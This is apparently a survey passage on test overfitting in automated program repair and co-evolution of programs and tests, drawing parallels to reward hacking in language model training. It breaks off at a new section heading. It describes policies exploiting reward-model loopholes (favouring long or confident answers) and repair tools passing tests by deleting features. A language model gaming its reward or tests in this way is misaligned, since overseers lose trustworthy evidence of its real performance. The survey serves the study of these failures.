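# Test overfitting in evolved programs, co-trained reward models, and the trustworthiness of self-generated tests

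## Tests, reward models and the problem they share

Test overfitting occurs when a program that a machine has written or repaired by trial and error passes the tests that guided the work but gives wrong answers on other inputs. Software researchers have studied it mostly in tools that fix bugs automatically. A similar problem occurs in the training of large language models, which also proceeds by trial and error, with an automatic score replacing a human judge. In both settings, a search heavily optimizes an easily computed stand-in for what people want.

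One remedy is to keep changing the measure, either by adding tests while the programs evolve or by retraining the reward model while the language model learns. But someone or something has to supply the correct answer for every new test.

### Specifications, tests and oracles

A *specification* is what a program should do on every input, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a function's whole specification might be to return the median of three numbers, which is the middle number when they are sorted. This covers infinitely many inputs. A *test* pairs one input with an expected answer, such as the numbers 1, 2, 3 with the answer 2. A *test suite* is a set of tests.

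Any test suite of this kind is an incomplete specification, which *Automatic Programming* (2024), on machine-written code, treats as common knowledge. *The State and Future of Genetic Improvement* (Langdon, Ding and colleagues, 2019) reports a workshop discussion in which tests were described as samples of a program's behaviour. Nobody can write enough tests to determine what a program will do in all circumstances, so someone still has to decide how it should behave between the samples.

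An *oracle* is whatever supplies the expected answer for a given input. It can be a person, a formal specification, or a reference solution, which is a program that people already accept as correct. A *trusted reference* is an oracle from outside the search or training that uses the tests. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) uses "oracle" a little more broadly, for any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. The survey distinguishes generating test inputs from supplying the expected answers. Researchers had worked on generating inputs automatically for nearly four decades, with much success, but none of those advances supplied the answers. A tool can generate a thousand triples of numbers, but something must still work out their medians. In most industrial testing no formal specification exists, and a person has to check the outputs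 by hand. Barr and colleagues also define a "ground truth" oracle, which is always right, but they say nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases.

A test suite is only a sample, so a program's score on the tests that shaped it is poor evidence of its quality. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, borrowed the usual precaution from machine learning. They gave a repair tool one suite to work with and judged the result on a second, independent suite of *held-out tests*. A program that passes the first suite but fails some of the second has overfitted. Held-out tests are also a sample, so they can reveal overfitting only in the behavior they check, and passing them all does not prove a program correct.

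### One loop of genetic improvement

*Genetic improvement* is automated search over edits to existing software. It grew out of genetic programming, which evolves programs from nothing. The newer field starts with code that already works, or nearly works. Brownlee, Haraldsson and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Improvement*, a conference tutorial, describe a system that began its work each day when the last user had logged out. It sorted the day's errors, built test cases with input data modelled on the data involved, and then searched for repairs. With the last step filled in from general practice, the search runs like this:

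1. Start from the code in use and generate 50 patches. Each patch is a list of small edits that copy, delete, replace or swap pieces of the code.
2. Apply each patch, run the tests, and count how many the patched program passes. That count is the patch's *fitness*.
3. Keep the fitter half of the patches.
4. Combine and mutate the survivors to make new patches, and go back to step 2.

GenProg, the repair tool for C programs that Smith and colleagues studied, stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out. The overnight system ended with a report, and a developer read the suggested patches before adopting or changing them.

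Random edits often break code, for example by leaving a variable undefined, so *Satori-SWE* (2025) uses a language model to propose mutations instead. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (2024) classes such systems as a form of genetic improvement. With either kind of mutation, the search uses only the tests, not the specification.

Tests are the goal in bug repair and a constraint in speed optimisation. In bug repair, some tests fail at the start, and the search looks for a version that passes them without failing the others. In speed optimisation, the program already gives acceptable answers, so the search minimises running time and uses the tests to reject versions that are fast because they skip the work. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) cites an earlier project that found code for Bowtie2, a widely used DNA-sequencing program, that ran 70 times faster on average. Developers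 can also loosen the constraint on purpose, accepting more errors in exchange for speed. Brownlee and colleagues show a face-detection program that took 191 seconds and got 1.04% of cases wrong. One evolved version took 99 seconds with 1.8% wrong, and another took 46 seconds with 15.4% wrong.

The oracle also differs between the two uses. Someone who only wants faster code can run the old program on any input and take its output as the expected answer, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. Langdon, Fredericks and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020*, describe this as treating the program as its own specification. This doesn't work for bug repair, because the old program gives the wrong output on the inputs that trigger the bug.

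### A wrong program that passes every test

Suppose a search for the median function has this suite of three tests:

- median(1, 2, 3) = 2
- median(9, 7, 4) = 7
- median(5, 8, 6) = 6

The following program passes all of them:

```
def median(a, b, c):
    return min(b, max(a, c))
```

The program takes the larger of the first and third numbers, then returns the smaller of that and the second number. The result is correct when the second number is the middle one or the largest, but when the second number is the smallest, the program wrongly returns it. It therefore handles four of the six possible orders of three different numbers. None of the three tests puts the smallest number second, so a search that stops when the tests pass would stop at this program.

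A fourth test, median(6, 2, 8) = 6, exposes the fault because the program returns 2. Another correct test, median(4, 9, 1) = 4, would not have helped, because the wrong program passes it.

Somebody also had to know that the answer was 6, which a person can see at a glance. Suppose instead that the search fills in the expected answer by running its best program so far. That program returns 2, so the new test becomes median(6, 2, 8) = 2, which the wrong program passes and every correct program fails. A useful test must therefore be *valid*, meaning that its expected answer is right, and *discriminating*, meaning that wrong programs fail it. The test with the numbers 4, 9, 1 is valid but does not discriminate against this program. The test with the expected answer 2 is invalid.

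Smith and colleagues found a real case of the same kind in a first-year programming course. A student's median function passed five of six tests that the tool KLEE had generated from the instructor's own solution, and six of seven tests that the instructor had written by hand. GenProg used the KLEE tests to produce a patch that passed all six. But the patched program failed two of the instructor's tests, including median(6, 2, 8) = 6, while the student's original had failed only one.

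The weakness of the KLEE suite lay in its inputs, many of which contained repeated numbers, such as 0, 0, 1. The student's code had a faulty check for equal numbers that happened to give the right result on those inputs. This hid the damage that the patch did elsewhere, even though the suite's expected answers were correct.

### Policies, reward models and KL divergence

A language model generates an answer piece by piece, choosing at random among likely continuations, so it can give many different answers to the same question. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unlike genetic improvement, which keeps the best programs, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the programs. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

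Developers can score code directly by running tests. A request such as "explain this contract to me" has no tests to run, and asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Developers therefore have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people prefer. Its scores then replace human judgments.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the result as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy score that training raises. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is a poor guide. *Overoptimisation* means raising the proxy past the point where true quality levels off or starts to fall. When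 the policy exploits a particular loophole, such as a reward model's tendency to give long or confident answers higher scores, researchers also call it *reward hacking*.

Developers commonly restrain this drift with a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of its starting model. To calculate it, take answers from the trained model and find how many times likelier each one is now than under the starting model. The average of the logarithms of those ratios is the divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in eight, the divergence is the logarithm of 8, which is 3 in base 2. Training then maximises

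average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away. The penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of the score. It contains no information about which answers are right, so a loophole close to the starting model's habits costs little to exploit.

### Group-relative training

Many of the experiments that train language models on tests use one method, *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later used group-relative training at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate how good a score the policy should expect on each problem. GRPO drops that network. The policy answers the same problem several times, and each answer competes with the average of its group:

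advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The median function shows what this does with imperfect tests. Suppose the policy writes four programs: two correct ones, the wrong program from above, and a cruder one that returns the second number. A program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives each program's advantage under the original three tests, then with a valid fourth test, then with the invalid one.

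| Program returns | Three tests | Fourth test: median(6, 2, 8) = 6 | Fourth test: median(6, 2, 8) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the median | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |
| the median, by another method | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |
| min(b, max(a, c)) | +0.58 | −1 | +1.73 |
| b | −1.73 | −1 | −0.58 |

With three tests, training reinforces the wrong program exactly as much as the correct ones. Adding the valid fourth test corrects this. If the invalid test is added instead, training reinforces only a wrong program and makes both correct programs less likely.

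If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, though a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls it back towards its starting model. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that this happens when all the answers pass or all of them fail. *RePO* (2025) describes the problem as most evident on tasks that are too easy or too hard, and when the policy's answers have grown too alike. With GRPO, the policy therefore learns only from tests that split the group into passes and failures. The invalid test in the table splits the group very well, and GRPO computes advantages from that split just as it would from a useful one.

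### The correspondence and its two questions

Evolving software and training a policy against a reward model line up roughly as follows.

| Evolving programs | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Program | Policy output |
| Test suite | Reward model |
| Specification | Intended behaviour |
| Added tests | Retrained reward model |

Reward models differ from tests in some ways, if only because a reward model estimates a judgement while a valid test records a correct answer. They are still similar enough that overfitting is a worry for both. Since 1990, researchers in evolutionary computing have tried to cure overfitting by *co-evolution*, in which programs and tests both change and are scored against each other. Retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers is similar. The overfitting seen in evolved programs might also occur when a reward model and a policy train against each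 other, or retraining might close the loopholes as fast as the policy finds them. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the two sides adapt to each other and often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

In programming, a language model can write the tests as well as the code. In joint training, a *coder* writes programs and a *tester* writes tests, and one model may play both roles. This provides an almost unlimited supply of tests, but the expected answers used to judge a program may come from the same model that wrote it. A further question is therefore whether, and under what conditions, such tests can be trusted for training.

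## 1990 to 2014: Evolving programs and tests together

### Sorting networks and their parasites

Evolving tests alongside programs first succeeded on a sorting problem. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, used simulated evolution to look for short *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison checks the numbers at two positions in a row and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The same list has to sort every possible row, and shorter lists are better. For rows of 16 numbers, the record fell from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969, where it still stood when Hillis wrote.

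A sorting network for three numbers that compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, sorts some inputs but not others. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but it turns 2, 3, 1 into 2, 1, 3 because the smallest number can move only one place to the left. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again fixes this. A network that sorts every row of 0s and 1s sorts every input, so testing all of those rows is a complete check. There are eight rows of length three, and the faulty network fails only on 1, 1, 0. For length 16, there are 65,536 rows.

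Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations on a massively parallel computer. Every network began with the same 32 comparisons, as do most of the shortest known networks. A network's score was the percentage of rows it sorted in a random sample, and the better half of the population bred. The best evolved network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

Hillis gave two reasons for the stall. First, the population settled early on a few decent networks, and most ways of improving them made them worse first. Second, the tests had become too easy. After a few generations, almost every surviving network sorted almost every row, so their scores barely differed. In the three-number example, a random row of 0s and 1s exposes the fault only one time in eight.

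Hillis then let the tests evolve too. He called the networks hosts and the tests parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 rows, and each network faced the parasite at its own location on a shared grid. The network scored by sorting the rows, and the parasite scored one point for each row the network failed to sort. Once many networks shared a weakness, the rows that exposed it multiplied. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low. Each generation also took less computing, because a few hard tests could replace many easy ones.

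Hillis called these results preliminary, and they come from a single problem. The runs with parasites also lasted longer, though extra time would probably have done little for the runs without them, which stalled so early. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* mentions that other researchers later applied the scoring rule to the travelling salesperson problem and to neural networks for classification.

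Sorting networks are unusually easy to check because they can only swap numbers. They never lose or add any, so if the output is in order, it is right. Every row of numbers that evolution produced was therefore a valid test, and nobody had to supply the expected answers.

### Programs and tests from a formal specification

For ordinary programs, something has to judge the output on whatever inputs evolution produces. Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, used a formal specification, which states in logic what counts as a correct result. For the median of three numbers, it could require that the result is one of the inputs, that at least two inputs are no larger than it, and that at least two are no smaller. A computer can use this specification to check any answer to any input, even though it doesn't give a method for finding the median.

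In outline, the method works like this:

1. The user writes the specification. The system creates one population of programs and another of tests.
2. The system runs programs on the test inputs, and the specification determines whether each output is right.
3. A program scores by the number of tests it does not fail. A test scores by the number of programs it makes fail.
4. The system breeds new programs and new tests from the high scorers and returns to step 2. A new test needs only a new input, because the specification covers every input already.

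*Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, Arcuri's (2009) doctoral thesis, illustrates how each run of a program on a test counts towards both the program's score and the test's score. The table below shows this for four median programs. One is the wrong program from the earlier example, min(b, max(a, c)), which fails when the second number is the smallest. Its mirror image, max(b, min(a, c)), fails when the second number is the largest.

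| Program returns | median(1, 2, 3) = 2 | median(6, 2, 8) = 6 | median(5, 9, 7) = 7 | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| min(b, max(a, c)) | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
| max(b, min(a, c)) | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| the median | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| **Test's score** | 0 | 2 | 2 | |

The test that every program passes scores nothing and will tend to die out, while the other two will spread.

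Without the specification, the same rule would reward wrong tests. All four programs, including the correct one, would fail a test with 100 as the expected answer for median(6, 2, 8), so that test would get the highest score in the table. When tests earn points for making programs fail, wrong expected answers score best unless something outside the competition rules them out.

In 2007 Arcuri and Yao reported success on four problems. Their longer account, *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development* (2014), covers seven: finding a maximum, checking whether values are all equal, classifying triangles, swapping two values, putting values in order, sorting, and finding a median. They had already applied the method to repair in *A Novel Co-Evolutionary Approach to Automatic Software Bug Fixing* (2008). The user supplied only a buggy program and its specification, and in preliminary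 experiments the system fixed bugs in a sorting algorithm. Arcuri's thesis extended the repair work to seven programs with five faulty versions of each.

The thesis also gives an early example of test overfitting, in which a simple wrong program passes every test in a set for the triangle problem. Given a specification, the system can generate a new, valid test that such a program fails. But the functions studied were all textbook functions that a simple logical formula can specify. Arcuri and Yao noted that writing a specification takes time, which developers often prefer to spend on the code.

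### GenProg: a fixed suite and no specification

*A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes GenProg, a tool for fixing real C programs. None of the eleven programs they tried had a formal specification, so GenProg used a fixed test suite that existed before the search began. *Negative* tests trigger the bug, and the program fails them at the start. *Positive* tests check behavior that is already correct and should stay that way.

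They could work without a specification because a program in need of repair already mostly works. Its developers have tests for its main functions, and whoever noticed the bug knows what the program should have done. The search needs no other expected answers.

A patch's fitness is a weighted sum of the tests it passes. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008. The faulty code converted the number of days since the start of 1980 into a year by repeatedly subtracting the length of a year. On the last day of a leap year, exactly 366 days remained, but the code subtracted 366 only when more than 366 remained, so it looped forever.

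The suite had five positive tests worth 1 point each and two negative tests worth 10 each, for a maximum of 25. The original program scored 5. In the first generation, one variant acquired two edits that made it pass a negative test but broke four of the five positive ones. Its score rose to 11. If every test had counted equally, the score would have dropped from 5 to 2. Five generations later, further edits to the same variant made it pass all seven tests. A clean-up step then removed a change that was unnecessary for passing the tests.

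The finished repair moves the subtraction so that it always runs in a leap year, and it gives the right year for every date. However, it leaves the day count at 0 instead of 366 on the last day of a leap year. This error is harmless in a fragment that prints only the year, but none of the tests could have detected it because they checked only the year.

GenProg kept the search manageable by editing only statements that ran when the bug occurred and copying new statements from elsewhere in the same program. In *atris*, which has 21,553 lines, this left 34 statements to concentrate on. GenProg found a patch that passed the test suite for each of the eleven programs, though for three of them fewer than one run in ten succeeded.

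Most of the suites contained five positive tests and one negative test, but the suite for atris had only three tests in all. Forrest and colleagues tried a larger suite on the Zune bug, with 24 tests instead of seven. The success rate rose only from 72% to 75%, while the average time to find a repair rose from 56 seconds to 641. They concluded that small suites were generally preferable. Small suites made the search faster, but a patch could break behaviour covered only by the omitted tests without lowering its score. They left the comparison with human repairs to future work, and later researchers measured how often such patches overfit. Forrest and colleagues also suggested using Arcuri's co-evolution to select tests. Selecting from an existing suite would require no new expected outputs, but it couldn't add inputs that the developers hadn't thought of.

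### How competitive co-evolution fails

Evolving the tests doesn't always help, even with a correct answer for every test. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, the computer scientist Edwin de Jong points out that merely changing the opponents over time doesn't guarantee overall progress. Researchers identified several ways the process can break down and studied most of them in very simple games.

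One is *disengagement*. Suppose ten programs each fail all ten tests. Every program scores 0 and every test scores 10, so all the programs are equally likely to reproduce. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group fails. But an evolving population continues to mutate at random, and most mutations are harmful.

*Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) showed this with a population of 25 hosts and another of 25 parasites, each a string of 100 zeros and ones. In each contest, the string with more ones won. Mutation favoured ones in the parasites, with a probability of 75%, and was neutral in the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites won every contest between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500. Both populations then decayed towards what mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts. They recovered only when a lucky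 mutation let some hosts win again. Such an imbalance is common, and early in Hillis's problem it favours the tests, because finding a row that is hard to sort is much easier than finding a network that is hard to defeat.

*Cycling* is another failure. Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) traces it to games in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. For example, suppose each player is a list of three numbers, and the player with the higher number in two of the three positions wins. If A = (1, 2, 3), B = (3, 1, 2) and C = (2, 3, 1), a population of Cs gives way to Bs, the Bs to As, and the As to Cs again. Each step looks like an improvement because the newcomer wins, but the population ends up where it began.

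Programs and tests can also cycle because of *forgetting*. Suppose every program in the population is min(b, max(a, c)). The test with 5, 9, 7 catches no errors and dies out, while the test with 6, 2, 8 takes over. If max(b, min(a, c)) then appears, it passes every current test and replaces the old program. The population can no longer handle 5, 9, 7, and no remaining test reveals this. Once mutation brings that test back, the sequence can run in reverse. The search may therefore never find a program that computes the median, even though every test has the correct expected answer.

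A population can also settle into an unproductive balance, with its programs split evenly between two kinds and half its tests aimed at each. Cartlidge and Bullock saw something similar in a matching game where they rewarded players for beating opponents that few others could beat. The players on one side, called hosts, split into two groups of specialists that together won about half their contests, and they did not find the generalist strategy that was available.

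The scores may not reveal any of this. In the game of counting ones, two evenly matched populations each win about half their contests, whether their strings contain 50 ones or 95. If the hosts fall from 60 ones to 50 while the parasites fall from 60 to 40, the hosts' win rate rises to nearly 100% even though they have become worse. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) concludes that the usual graph of fitness over time is useless for co-evolution. To tell whether the populations have improved, researchers need a measure that is independent of the competition. For sorting networks, they can use the full set of rows of 0s and 1s, but for most programs they would need held-out tests with trustworthy answers.

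### Rewarding tests for less than total victory

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy for disengagement was to stop giving the highest reward to the parasites that won most often. They called this *reduced virulence*, after natural parasites that do better by keeping their hosts alive. A parasite's score, x, is its number of wins divided by that of the best parasite in the same generation. Its fitness is then

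f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ is a number between 0.5 and 1. Fitness peaks at 1 when x equals λ. With λ = 1, more wins are always better, as in Hillis's experiment. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one gets a fitness of 1, while the best one gets 0.89. With λ = 0.5, the best parasite gets 0.

When Cartlidge and Bullock introduced λ = 0.75 at generation 250 of the run described above, the second period of disengagement did not occur. When they used it from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both reached higher levels than before. They had earlier tried a similar rule on sorting networks for 13 numbers, in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). It clearly helped in populations of 25, but helped less at 50 and less still at 100. Disengagement is more likely in small populations, so the pattern fits their explanation, but they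 considered it only suggestive because they had not observed disengagement directly in the sorting problem.

The method doesn't guarantee success. If λ is too low, the tests become too easy and the search stalls short of the best solution. As of 2003, Cartlidge and Bullock had found no successful way to adjust λ automatically during a run. The formula also can't restart a competition once every parasite wins every contest, because x is then 1 for all of them and they remain tied.

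Reduced virulence also assumes that the oracle is right, though it offers some protection against absurd answers. Every program fails the test median(6, 2, 8) = 100, so with λ = 0.5 the test's fitness would be 0. But only some programs fail the invalid test from the earlier example, median(6, 2, 8) = 2, and the formula rewards such mixed results.

### Treating each test as a separate objective

Forgetting happens partly because a total score doesn't show which tests a program passes. Ficici and Pollack (2001), in *Pareto Optimality in Coevolutionary Learning*, proposed treating each opponent as a separate objective, an approach called *Pareto co-evolution*. One program *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In the table of median programs, neither min(b, max(a, c)) nor max(b, min(a, c)) dominates the other, so both are worth keeping, even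 if one has a higher total on the current tests. The correct program dominates both.

In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), de Jong and Pollack proved that a search can compare a given set of programs accurately without using all of the infinitely many possible inputs as objectives. It is enough to have one test for each *distinction* that any test could make, meaning each case in which one program can outscore another. A set of n programs has at most n² distinctions, so 100 tests are enough for ten programs. Comparing the programs by dominance on these tests gives the same result as comparing them on the true qualities that the tests are meant to reveal.

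The theorem concerns only the programs already present and doesn't guarantee that the search will find better ones. Finding the right tests also requires a search, and De Jong and Pollack's algorithm looks for tests that make new distinctions between programs. They found that keeping every program that no other program dominates could let the population get worse, so their algorithm replaces a program only with one that dominates it. This rule can stall a search if an improvement takes several steps to show up in the test results.

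The proof also explicitly assumes that every real improvement produces a better result on some test, and that no test indicates an improvement where there is none. The incorrect test median(6, 2, 8) = 2 violates this assumption, because min(b, max(a, c)) passes it and the true median fails it. The correct program then no longer dominates the wrong one.

### Archives of old tests

Another way to prevent forgetting is to keep testing players against old opponents. The common version stores the best players of recent generations, but it doesn't guarantee progress, which requires a stricter archive. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) describes an earlier method by Christopher Rosin that alternates between searching for a player that beats every opponent in the archive and searching for an opponent that beats every player in it. If the archive can grow without limit,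 this method never loses progress. However, it gets stuck when no single player can beat all the opponents, as happens when doing well on some tests means doing badly on others.

De Jong's method combines Pareto dominance with an archive that stores programs and tests separately. It adds a new program if no stored program dominates it or has exactly the same results. It adds a new test if the stored tests would have missed the value of a new program and the new test reveals it. It deletes programs that others dominate but never deletes tests.

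De Jong proved that if one program in this archive can pass a certain group of stored tests, some program in the archive will always be able to pass that group. This is because the archive keeps every test and removes a program only when another does at least as well on all of them. Each program that enters also passes some group of tests that no single program in the archive could pass before.

In the median example, the test with 5, 9, 7 would stay in the archive after the programs could pass it. A program that failed the test could still enter, but could not displace one that passed.

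The guarantee depends on a supply of better programs from outside the archive. If the numbers of possible programs and tests are finite, and each has some chance of turning up, the archive eventually contains the best trade-offs over all possible tests, though this could take impractically long. In an artificial game where mutation made players worse on average, de Jong's archive produced steady progress over 10,000 generations, while the same search without the archive got worse. But the number of stored tests kept growing, so each new program took more work to check. De Jong also showed that the guarantee is lost if, to save work, the archive keeps only a fixed number of layers of the best programs and the tests that separate them. Researchers training language models to write code and tests later returned to the basic idea by replaying old tests that a model had failed.

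A permanent archive also makes the oracle's mistakes permanent. If the archive admits the wrong test median(6, 2, 8) = 2, no correct program can ever displace min(b, max(a, c)), because min(b, max(a, c)) passes that test and every correct program fails it.

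## 2015 to 2021: Measuring how often test-passing programs are wrong

In 2012 the developers of GenProg reported that it had patched 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. They counted a bug as patched when the program passed the same tests that had guided the search. Smith and colleagues, including GenProg's co-developer Claire Le Goues, reviewed the literature in 2015 and found that most evaluations of test-based repair judged patches this way. Few researchers had checked patches against tests that the tools had not used.

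### Two independent suites for each program

A fair check needed many buggy programs that each had two separate test suites. Smith and colleagues found them in the first-year programming course mentioned earlier, which had about 200 students. The six assignments included finding a median, counting syllables and turning a score into a grade, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines of C. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. After each submission, a grading program showed them how many tests they had passed, but not which ones. The submissions included 998 different buggy programs.

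The instructor had written six to nine tests for each assignment, based on its requirements. KLEE produced the second suite by analysing the instructor's solution and choosing inputs that together covered every branch in the code. Both suites therefore took their expected answers from the instructor and differed mainly in their inputs.

Smith and colleagues tried two repair tools. GenProg evolves its patches, while TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits. Both worked on the 778 programs that passed at least one of the instructor's tests and failed at least one. Each tool made 20 attempts per program with the full test suite and another 20 with random samples of the suite at each of three smaller sizes. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given for 59.9% of the programs, and TrpAutoRepair did so for 57.1%.

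Smith and colleagues then ran the patched programs on the KLEE tests. The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of them, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Held-out test suites have since become one of the two established ways to judge repairs, along with inspection by hand. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in language models.

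These averages don't show whether the patches improved the programs, because the buggy programs had already passed some of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared each program before and after the repair. The more of the instructor's tests a program passed at the start, the more likely TrpAutoRepair's patch was to break something else. GenProg's patches, on average, slightly harmed programs that had passed less than 75% of the instructor's tests and barely improved the rest. Smith and colleagues concluded that both tools helped poor programs and endangered good ones, but this fits their TrpAutoRepair results better than their GenProg results.

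The students' own final submissions, used as a human comparison, also overfitted. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools, though the students' work varied more in quality. The students could read the requirements but saw only how many tests they passed, while the tools could run the tests but had no requirements. The comparison also involved only beginners on short exercises, so it is weak evidence about experienced programmers.

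Smith and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overfitting. The first was to trim unnecessary edits from a finished patch, as GenProg normally does, on the theory that a small patch is less likely to contain special handling for the tests. This made no measurable difference. The second was to combine several patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer. Voting can help only if the patches make different mistakes, and these patches were mostly too similar. The only improvement, for TrpAutoRepair patches made from KLEE tests, was negligible.

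### Patches that delete the problem

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the 414 patches behind GenProg's 55 reported successes. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output on every input in the test suite used to generate the patch. All 414 should have met this standard, but only 110 did.

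The other 304 passed because of faults in the scripts that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, so a program could write the wrong image and pass. For the PHP programming language, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's setup ran it on the patched version of PHP. If a patch made PHP crash, the script could crash too, and the setup recorded a pass because it ignored the part of the result that showed the crash. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

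Only five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and those five fixed two of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues compared the patches with the developers' own fixes. For each plausible but incorrect patch, they wrote a test that exposed the fault, which other researchers can run to check the verdict.

Although many of the patches looked complicated, 104 of the 110 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Often only one test used a particular feature, and that test failed because of the bug. Removing the feature let that test pass, and no other test checked for the feature. For example, libtiff had a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary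 files.

Qi and colleagues also checked the eleven repairs reported in GenProg's first papers. Nine were wrong, and the two correct ones were for example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

Kali, a tool built to test how well deletion alone would do, can only remove behaviour. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. Kali has fewer than 1,700 possible patches for each bug, while GenProg appears to have tens of thousands. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 plausible and two correct for GenProg. On these bugs, GenProg's evolutionary search had no advantage over simply removing behaviour.

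Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the known wrong patches, and reran the searches that had produced incorrect patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to rule those out, GenProg found no patches.

Later papers sometimes quote these results misleadingly. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives an overfitting rate of 92% to 98% for the three tools that Qi and colleagues examined. Those figures match the share of bugs that each tool failed to fix correctly, including bugs for which it found no patch. The share of plausible patches that were wrong works out to 95% for GenProg, 91% for TrpAutoRepair and 89% for AE. The same paper cites a 2018 study that found rates of 73% to 81% on Smith's student programs and the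 CodeFlaws collection.

### Real Java projects and formal specifications

Smith's programs were tiny, and GenProg's C benchmark had poor tests. In 2020, *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, by Motwani, Soto and colleagues, repeated the two-suite experiment on 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects. It tested GenProg, TrpAutoRepair and two tools that imitate common edits by developers, Par and SimFix. The developers' own tests guided the repairs. For the held-out tests, a tool called EvoSuite generated the inputs, and the developers' fixed version of the code supplied the expected outputs. This method therefore works only for bugs that developers have already fixed.

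Together, the tools patched 106 of the bugs. For 71 of those, the held-out tests covered the relevant code well enough to judge the patches. The share of patches that passed every held-out test ranged from 13.8% for Par to 46.1% for SimFix.

On average, the patched programs passed about 96% of the held-out tests, down from 98.3% for the buggy versions, though still far more than the student programs passed. Motwani and colleagues also looked at each tool's best patch for each bug and found that only 35% of these improved the program, while 28.5% broke more tests than they fixed.

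Motwani and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it failed any held-out test. This could reject correct patches, because the developers' version may do things that the specification doesn't require, and the researchers acknowledged that their tests favour patches that behave like the developers' fix. A wrong patch can also pass every held-out test. The researchers considered this the larger problem and expected the true rate of overfitting to be higher than they measured.

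A complete formal specification avoids both problems because it covers every input and states only what the program must do. *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair* (Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to judge patches from seven repair tools. An automated verifier checked each patched Java program against its specification, and about 59% of the patches were correct. Nilizadeh's doctoral dissertation, *Test Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2021), describes a collection of 597 buggy programs with full specifications that he built for this research.

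This is far better than the 5% of GenProg's plausible patches that Qi and colleagues found correct, but it doesn't show that repair tools had improved that much. The tools and tests were different, and each of Nilizadeh's programs contained exactly one bug and was simple enough for a verifier to handle. Even so, about two in five patches were wrong by a standard that didn't depend on the choice of test inputs.

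A specification can also guide the repair itself, as in Arcuri and Yao's experiments, but a partial one can leave room for overfitting. Motwani and colleagues cite results for AutoFix, a tool guided by contracts (conditions that developers write into their code). People who inspected its patches by hand judged 59% of them correct.

### Overfitting when the goal is speed

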